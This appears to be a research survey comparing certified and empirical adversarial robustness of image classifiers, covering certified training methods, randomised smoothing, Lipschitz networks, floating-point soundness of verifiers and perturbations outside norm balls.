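At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by about 11 points since 2018. At 8/255, it has risen by less than one point since 2021, and most of the progress has been in clean accuracy. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, reached in 2022 by SortNet, a different kind of network whose outputs by design cannot change by more than its inputs do. Its clean accuracy was 54.84%.

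| Year | Method | Verifier | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Convex outer bound, residual network | the same bound | 68.28% | 53.89% | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| 2018 | IBP | integer programming | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | its own bounds | 71.52% | 53.97% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| 2020 | COLT | integer programming | 78.4% | 60.5% | – | – |
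| 2021 | IBP with short warm-up | intervals | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| 2023 | SABR | MN-BaB | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| 2023 | TAPS | MN-BaB | 75.09% | 61.56% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| 2023 | STAPS | MN-BaB | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |
| 2024 | CC-IBP | OVAL | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | OVAL | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
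| 2026 | CC-Dist | OVAL | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| 2026 | SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

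## How far certified robustness trails empirical robustness in 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT certifies 35.84% of test images. Melis and colleagues also attacked this network, and it kept 36.69% accuracy, so a perfect verifier could certify less than one percentage point more. Other networks keep 75% accuracy under the same attacks, but nobody can certify them.

These figures describe two gaps. The single-network gap is the difference between one network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, which is the most a better verifier could add to the certified accuracy. The best-network gap is the difference between the highest accuracy under attack and the highest certified accuracy that any network has reached. It measures how much accuracy a user currently gives up to get certificates.

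### The gap on a single network

After certified training, the gap between the same network's empirical and certified robustness is often small. The table below includes a plain IBP network from *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024). The attack was PGD in the first two rows and AutoAttack in the others. The last row is the version of CC-Dist that Melis and colleagues retrained.

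| Year | Network | Dataset and radius | Under attack | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Convex outer bound | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.89% | 94.18% | 1.71 |
| 2018 | IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.77% | 32.04% | 2.73 |
| 2024 | IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.43% | 29.02% | 0.41 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
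| 2026 | AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, retrained | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |

The gap between certified and empirical robustness is wider at small radii, where these methods rely more on branch and bound. At 2/255, the retrained CC-Dist network withstood attacks better than AD-CERT, and its ten-point gap means a better verifier could still raise its certified accuracy considerably.

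A network can have a small gap and still be poor. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has no gap, because its clean, attack and certified accuracy are all 10%.

After adversarial training, almost none of a network's accuracy under attack can be certified. AD-CERT's teacher at 8/255 has 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but when Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, it certified none of them.

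### The gap between the best networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, most of them adversarially trained. It ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 because researchers kept testing their own defences with badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and needs no gradients, so a defence that only makes gradients uninformative does not stop it.

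RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence and records the lowest accuracy found. For the leading network of October 2020, an additional attack lowered the recorded accuracy only from 65.88% to 65.87%. The leaderboard accepts certified networks too, but focuses on empirical robustness.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in July 2026 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is a 94-layer wide residual network with an added operation, MeanSparse, which replaces feature values close to their mean with the mean, because small variations there carry little information about the class but an attacker can exploit them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the underlying network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Without MeanSparse,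 it reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the version without MeanSparse first. The difference between the two versions is too small to affect the comparison with certified networks.

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
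| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The networks also differ greatly in size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues list 267 million parameters for the 70-layer version of their design and 316 million for the 82-layer version, so the 94-layer version should have about 365 million. They trained the 94-layer version on 500 million samples, with roughly one real image for every seven generated ones. AD-CERT's seven-layer network has about 17 million parameters, nearly all in one fully connected layer, and was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

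The next table shows that the gap between the best empirical and the best certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has grown since 2018. The 2018 empirical figure is accuracy under PGD, and the later ones are accuracy under AutoAttack. The certified figures are the best from networks trained without extra images.

| Year | Best under attack | Best certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
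| 2018 | 45.8% | 32.04% | 13.8 |
| 2020 | 65.88% | 33.38% | 32.5 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 40.39% | 30.7 |
| 2026 | 75.28% | 40.39% | 34.9 |

Even the average adversarially trained network is well ahead of the best certified one. Bunzel calculated a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 networks in this track, 13 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy is larger. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, about 6 points above the RobustBench leader and 45 above SortNet.

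The best-network gap compares an upper bound on one network's robust accuracy with a lower bound on another's. The empirical leader's true robust accuracy may be below 75.28%, and no verifier can check this for a network of its size. In Tjeng and colleagues' exact tests on a small MNIST architecture, PGD overstated robustness by at most ten points. A 35-point error under the stronger AutoAttack seems unlikely but is possible.

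### Splitting the gap into parts

AD-CERT's teacher makes it possible to estimate where the points are lost. The RobustBench leader is 39.4 points ahead of AD-CERT's certified accuracy, and this difference has three parts:

| From | To | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader under attack, 75.28% | Teacher under attack, 41.99% | 33.3 |
| Teacher under attack, 41.99% | AD-CERT student under attack, 36.69% | 5.3 |
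| Student under attack, 36.69% | Student certified, 35.84% | 0.9 |

Most of the gap is between the leader and the teacher, before certification is involved. Both were adversarially trained, but the leader is far larger and deeper and was trained on far more images with a more advanced recipe. Making the network certifiable lowers accuracy under attack by another 5.3 points and clean accuracy by 20 points. The verifier's failures account for less than one point of the gap.

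Certified training might not gain 33 points from the same network size and data. Verifiers also affect the outcome indirectly, because they restrict training to networks with few unstable ReLUs and fairly tight bounds. If those restrictions prevent a network from using its size or extra images, they also account for part of the 33 points.

### Regularisation at small and large radii

De Palma and colleagues measured how much empirical robustness a network loses when it is trained on interval bounds. They trained the usual seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, gradually increasing the perturbation radius on the same schedule for every method. PGD-5 and PGD-10 stand for adversarial training with five and ten attack steps. The first four rows show AutoAttack accuracy.

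| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |
| IBP, certified accuracy | 29.02% | 21.62% | 16.56% |

At 8/255, pure IBP scores almost eleven points lower than PGD-10, which supports the view that interval bounds over-regularise. At 16/255, the difference is within the variation between runs. At 24/255, IBP scores 1.6 points higher, which is more than the reported uncertainty of about half a point for each, even though its training uses no attacks. Almost all of IBP's robustness is also certified.

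Exp-IBP combines the attack loss and the interval loss by multiplication:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

De Palma and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the best network had zero certified accuracy under interval bounds. Tightening the interval bounds somewhat during training therefore helps against attacks at this radius, but certifying the network with those bounds requires tightening them much more.

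The interval penalty helps most when the attack used in training is weak. Networks trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose nearly all robustness to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. At 24/255, networks trained with N-FGSM, a single-step attack with added noise, averaged 0.23% AutoAttack accuracy. With the same attack, Exp-IBP reached 14.79%, and ForwAbs, a penalty that requires less computation, reached 14.39%. ForwAbs multiplies the input widths by the absolute weights of each layer, ignoring the ReLUs, and needs only one additional forward pass. Interval bounds certified less than 0.5% of images for the ForwAbs networks at this radius, so networks can benefit from tighter bounds without being certifiable.

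IBP's advantage over PGD-10 has limits. An accuracy of 16.73% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The PGD-10 baseline is also plain adversarial training on a small network, without the generated images and other improvements used by the RobustBench leader. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, PGD-10 did better than IBP, with 6.15% compared to 3.78%.

Results at 8/255 vary between studies. De Palma and colleagues note that Gowal and colleagues in 2018, and later Mao and colleagues, found that certified training outperformed multi-step adversarial training at this radius. On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT's student kept 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.83% for its adversarially trained teacher, so certified training does not always reduce robustness under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the strongest adversarial baselines of the same design are still ahead and have much higher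 clean accuracy.

### Size and depth

Greater depth helps adversarial training but loosens interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues tried to train certifiable networks with an 18-layer residual design and a 30-epoch schedule common in adversarial training. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, MTL-IBP could not exceed negligible certified accuracy using interval bounds, while Exp-IBP reached almost 20%.

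The two losses behave differently because the interval loss on a deep network can be enormous at the start of training. MTL-IBP adds a fixed share of it to the attack loss. A large share makes the total explode, and a share small enough to prevent that soon has no effect. For Exp-IBP, the gradient of the logarithm of the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{adv}}}{L_{\text{adv}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{IBP}}}{L_{\text{IBP}}}$$

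so only relative changes matter, and halving the interval loss counts equally whether it starts at a billion or at ten. On shallow networks, where the interval loss is moderate, the methods behave much alike.

Certified training also competes better on robustness to attacks when the network is shallower. With the short schedule, Exp-IBP matched PGD-10 at 24/255 on a five-layer network but not on the 18-layer network. Xu and colleagues' 2020 results fit this pattern, since their residual and densely connected networks had no higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than a plain convolutional network.

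The number of parameters seems to matter less. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, using the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point above the larger one and 31 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. It is still almost five times as large as the seven-layer design, and it has 82 layers, a depth at which interval bounds are extremely loose unless their growth is controlled.

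### Training data

For adversarial training, more images clearly help. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law of the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, the best use of additional computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. One of their networks trained on generated images alone and still reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

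The law predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, so improvements in empirical robustness could widen the gap between the best empirical and certified networks by at most about 15 more points. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024, so large further gains would need better methods as well as more computation.

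Extra images have helped certified training much less. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to certified training and improved the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 1.39 points. A gain of that size would reduce the best-network gap in 2026 from 34.9 to 33.5 points. Altstidl and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how far a network's test accuracy falls below its training accuracy. Strong regularisation keeps this difference small, so extra images have little overfitting to correct.

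These results suggest that the lack of data results from the other limits more than it causes the gap. Certified networks at 8/255 are shallow because deep ones have loose bounds, and strongly regularised because they have to be verifiable. Such networks cannot make much use of millions of additional images. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has trained a certified network on anything close to 500 million samples.

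### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network's layers altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one that predicts whichever class $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

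Suppose $f$ returns class A with probability $p > 1/2$ around $x$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise, which can lower this probability only so fast. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier the probability after the move is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result stays above one half, and class A therefore still wins, as long as

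$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, for example, the certified radius is 0.64.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They classify 100,000 noisy copies of the image and calculate a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Unlike a deterministic proof, each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to the original network.

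Randomized smoothing works with any network that can classify noisy images, because it uses only the network's predictions. This made certification feasible on full-size ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. But certifying each image takes a very large number of network evaluations.

Smoothing is much weaker for l-infinity perturbations. If each of the $d$ input values changes by $\epsilon$, the l2 length of the change is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering the whole l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 takes an l2 radius of 1.74. At 2/255 the required l2 radius is 0.43, which smoothing certifies for many images. For a full-size ImageNet image with 150,528 values, an l-infinity radius of 4/255 requires an l2 radius of 6.1.

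The noise has to grow accordingly. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the lower limit on $p$ allows a certified radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$. The ImageNet example therefore needs noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would leave little of the image visible.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of distributions with independent noise on each input value, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so switching to another of these distributions would not solve the problem.

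### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A Lipschitz-constrained network limits how fast its outputs can change. If its function from image to logits is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, the logits as a vector never move further than the image does. The margin between two classes can then shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2$, and the prediction is certified up to a radius of

$$\frac{f_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

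This takes one ordinary forward pass and involves no probability of error. The same idea works for ordinary networks in principle, but multiplying the limits of many layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the combined limit is a factor of 1,024, even if no input comes close to it.

Lipschitz networks therefore use layers designed to limit how much distances can grow. An orthogonal matrix preserves every l2 distance exactly, so stacking such matrices never loosens the bound. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson update the weights so that the matrices stay orthogonal throughout training. They replace convolutions with shifts, which move features to neighbouring positions so that the matrices can combine information from different parts of the image. The activation is based on the absolute value, which also never increases a distance.

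Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, trained on ImageNet, improved certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz networks. They are several times larger than the RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10, so deterministic certificates do not by themselves limit a network to a few million parameters.

However, *LipNeXt* reports that further scaling on the smaller datasets raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and Hu and colleagues added generated images to correct this. Data therefore limits these large l2 networks more directly than it appears to limit small interval-trained ones. Earlier Lipschitz networks were already large by the standards of certified training. One with 136 million parameters had 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 108/255, which LipNeXt did not exceed.

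SortNet applies the same principle to the l-infinity norm. Its units sort the distances between their inputs and learned values, then take a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. No output can change by more than the largest change to an input, so a margin above $2\epsilon$ certifies the image. The method works unusually well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but not in general. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.94%, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, it certifies 18.18%, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT.

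### Why l2 and l-infinity figures do not compare

The l2 results cover different perturbations from the l-infinity results at 8/255, which look much worse. For an input with $d$ dimensions, an l2 certificate of radius $r$ covers all l-infinity perturbations only up to size $r/\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, the common l2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees robustness to changing every pixel value by at most 0.65 of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. For an l2 radius of 1 on a full-size ImageNet image, the limit is 0.66 of a step.

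An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 does not cover every l2 perturbation within radius 36/255, because the l2 ball lets a single pixel value change by 36/255 and the l-infinity ball allows only 8/255. Neither certificate implies the other, and no conversion factor makes the accuracies comparable.

Accuracy under attack depends on the choice of norm. RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 track for an l2 radius of 0.5, which Bunzel describes as a weaker threat than l-infinity at 8/255. The average AutoAttack accuracy is 76.36% in the l2 track and 53.44% in the l-infinity track, although the two tracks contain different networks.

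Comparing certified accuracy under one norm with empirical accuracy under another can also make the gap between them look smaller than it is. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines Lipschitz layers with random filters and noise inside the network. It reports gains over earlier defences of up to 7.3% in certified l2 accuracy on one medical dataset and up to 3.1% in accuracy under l-infinity attacks on another. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the network can be certified against the l-infinity attacks it withstands.

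For the l-infinity norm, certified accuracy on ImageNet is still low. Among methods that combine attacks with interval bounds, CC-Dist has the best result, 14.12% at a radius of 1/255 on images reduced to 64×64 pixels. The 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius four times as large.

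## What a norm-ball certificate leaves unproved

A certificate at radius $\epsilon$ for an image $x$ proves that every image in the ball gets the same prediction:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\max_j f_j(x') = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

Here $f$ is the function that the network's weights define in exact arithmetic. If the method is sound, which the 2018 cascades were not, this guarantee covers one image, one radius and one norm. It does not depend on the correct label, so a certificate can be valid even if the prediction is wrong.

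### Certificates for wrong labels

Valid certificates for wrong labels are common on harder datasets. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports the share of test images certified for each network and the share certified with the correct label. On MNIST at an l2 radius of 0.3, fewer than one certificate in 200 was for a wrong label. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, 46.12% of the images were certified but only 35.95% were certified with the correct label, so 22% of the certificates were for wrong labels.

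A certificate is still some evidence that the prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, the same figures imply that the network was right on 78% of certified images and 40% of the others.

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set. If new images come from the same distribution, it estimates the share that the network will both classify correctly and certify, with a standard error of about half a percentage point for a test set of 10,000 images. For a particular new image, one can compute the bound but can't check whether the predicted label is correct. If the new images come from a different source, such as another camera, certified accuracy on them may differ from the test-set figure.

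### Proofs in real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers assume the network computes with real numbers. A deployed network usually works with floating-point numbers of 32 bits or fewer and rounds after each operation, so its output depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, so $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. The order of the sums in a convolution varies between software libraries and between processors, so the same weights give slightly different networks.

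Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these errors to defeat Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver. They adversarially trained small convolutional networks for MNIST at radius 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, then attacked images in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the solver only just declares it robust. The smallest margin in the ball changes continuously with brightness, so it can come as close to zero as desired.
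2. Use the solver to find the image in the ball with almost the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel and keep those that lower the computed margin, until rounding flips the prediction.

The experiment covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five implementations of convolution, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, it found an adversarial example that the solver had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the other implementations but rounds less accurately, was the most vulnerable, failing on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

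Ordinary test images are much safer because few of them lie so close to the limit. A loose verifier also leaves some margin for error. For example, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

An attacker who supplies the network can get past this slack. Jia and Rinard built a network with a hidden unit whose largest possible input is exactly zero, so in real arithmetic it never activates. The unit's output is one logit, and the other logit is always $10^{-7}$. CROWN certified that the second class always wins, but in all five implementations rounding errors could raise the first logit above the second. Multiplying both logits by $10^7$ and clipping them would make the scores look normal.

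Certifying a slightly larger radius is not a sound remedy for rounding errors, since an attacker can scale them up. A verifier can instead round all its bounds outward to allow for the network's errors, but the proof then holds only for the implementation the verifier models. Coarse quantisation could remove the errors altogether. If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the error is less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

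### What sound rounding costs

Murray studied rounding in Lipschitz certificates, which compare each margin with the most it could shrink within the ball. These certificates are conservative, so their slack might have covered the rounding errors. On normally trained networks, a PGD search found no false certificates for test images at the standard radii.

Murray produced false certificates by manipulating the networks. He added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a second bias at the output to cancel it. The bounds on the margins do not depend on the biases, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network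 produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of that network's certificates.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin:

$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\epsilon + E_j$$

where $L_j$ limits how fast the exact margin over class $j$ can change, and $E_j$ limits the effect of rounding anywhere in the ball. The table gives certified accuracy with and without this extra term. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network to reduce $E_j$.

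| Dataset and l2 radius | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

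The large loss on CIFAR-10 occurs because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 combines large inputs with a small certified radius. Network size does not explain the loss, because the network for EMNIST, a 62-class dataset of handwritten letters and digits, has the same architecture. With 64-bit arithmetic, the extra term does not reduce the number of images certified, but with 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies none.

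GPUPoly, an older verifier that allows for rounding, lost much more. It uses linear bound propagation and certifies l-infinity perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.00254, its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray counted only part of the 32-bit rounding. On MNIST it fell only from 97.09% to 96.73%. These networks had Lipschitz training, so the losses may differ for networks trained on interval bounds.

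According to Murray, α,β-CROWN assumes real arithmetic both for the network and for its own computation. The certified accuracies it produced for AD-CERT and other recent methods therefore apply to idealised networks without rounding error. Rounding probably affects few of the test images, but no proof covers the deployed networks.

### Changes that fall outside a norm ball

Wong and Kolter (2017) and Wong et al. (2018) recognised that small norm balls leave out many realistic changes. Rotating a photograph, blurring it or adding glasses to a face can change some pixels by a large part of their range. In a row of pixels that changes from black to white, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours raises the last black pixel from 0 to 1/3, more than ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

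A larger l-infinity ball does not solve the problem. When pixels range from 0 to 1, the image in which every pixel is 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every other image. Every ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains that image, so a network cannot certify two images as different classes at that radius.

It is better to describe only the images that a particular change can produce. Let $b * x$ be a fully blurred copy of the image $x$, and let $t$ run from 0 to 1:

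$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,(b * x)$$

Every pixel is a linear function of the single number $t$, so a verifier can place a linear layer in front of the network and treat $t$ as the input. Brückner and Lomuscio describe camera shake, box blur and sharpening this way in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*. Separate certificates for blur and pixel noise do not cover an image with both, because the noise then acts on the blurred image. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) includes both in the added layer, so existing verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can check the combination.

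These methods verify networks that have already been trained. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) extends certified training to convolutional perturbations, including motion blur from a shaking camera. Its motivation is that even slight blur can make vision models fail in critical applications.

Certified training for geometric changes came earlier. Rotation is harder to describe than blur because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* introduced a verifier that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than the best earlier one, fast enough to use in the training loss. The experiments included a self-driving-car dataset as well as the usual small-image datasets.

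Glasses are more like a patch, a small area in which an attacker can set every pixel freely. A 2×2 patch has 729 possible positions on an MNIST image, and a certificate has to cover them all. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 91.63% for a four-layer convolutional network trained on all positions. Training on one random position at a time took less than 1/200 of the time but lowered certified accuracy to 81.87%. Training on ten positions chosen with guidance gave 88.85%.

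An attacker who must use the same perturbation for many images has less freedom than a norm ball allows, because they cannot tailor it to each image. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) adapts SABR, the small-box method, to this case. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its training took about four times as long as SABR's, which took roughly four hours on the same hardware.

A more realistic perturbation set may be only an approximation. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes verifying an industrial wildfire detector against blur. The manufacturer's blur model contains operations that verifiers do not support, so the project trained a second network to imitate it and verified the two networks together. The imitation's error was negligible compared with the sensor noise, but strictly speaking the proof covers only the imitation. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to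 Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies larger, meaningful changes by using a region that follows the data manifold, roughly the set of natural-looking inputs, instead of extending equally in all directions.

### Do certificates make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even reduce it. Their main point is that a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input, because adversarial examples can have certificates too.

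This objection holds only for adversarial examples further from the original image than the certified radius, because Wong and Kolter's detector flags all closer ones. It therefore applies to stronger attackers and to ordinary mistakes, neither of which is ruled out by a certificate of this kind.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers narrow their search by showing where no adversarial examples exist. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. That makes sense if the attacker can only query the model, but an attacker with the weights can compute the certificates anyway. In both cases, a certified ball still contains no adversarial examples, even if the attacker knows the certificate.

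The objection that a certificate may cover the wrong threat is stronger. A certificate in one norm may leave a network open to an attack that is much smaller when measured in another, and rotations may fall outside what either norm's certificate covers. A defender can at least calculate what a certificate covers before any attack, which is impossible for a defence that has only survived known attacks. Several sound certificates for the same network can also protect against several kinds of change at once. But an attacker needs only one change that nobody thought to include, and better bounds cannot prevent that.

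Cullen and colleagues object that, even within the chosen norm, certified radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks, and that a radius means little to a user who does not know how far apart the classes are. A small certificate still rules out some attacks, and on MNIST the radii are large enough to include visible changes. The criticism holds on ImageNet, where l-infinity certified accuracy is low even at 1/255.

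Cullen and colleagues also raise practical objections about cost, testing and software. They describe interval propagation and convex relaxation as infeasible for complex architectures and high-dimensional data. Plain intervals are quick to compute, so low accuracy is the better objection to them. They also ask for comparisons that help users choose between methods. They see the verification competition as a start but note that it leaves out randomised smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Their complaint that tests rely too heavily on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is fair, and projects such as the wildfire detector are still exceptions.

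They call for open, carefully checked software like OpenDP, a library for privacy guarantees. Murray has since proved the theory behind the rounding-aware certifier in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that runs the certifier has no such proof. Murray's false certificates came from a method with a formally verified certifier, so checking the code is not enough if the proof assumes the wrong arithmetic.

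Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guarantee" may make users complacent and lead them to neglect other defences, which is their answer to the argument that partial protection is better than none. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, and they offer no measurements of how people who deploy certified models behave. The risk is plausible, but it comes from how people describe certificates, so a supplier can reduce it by stating the norm, the radius, the arithmetic and the share of wrong labels among the certified predictions.
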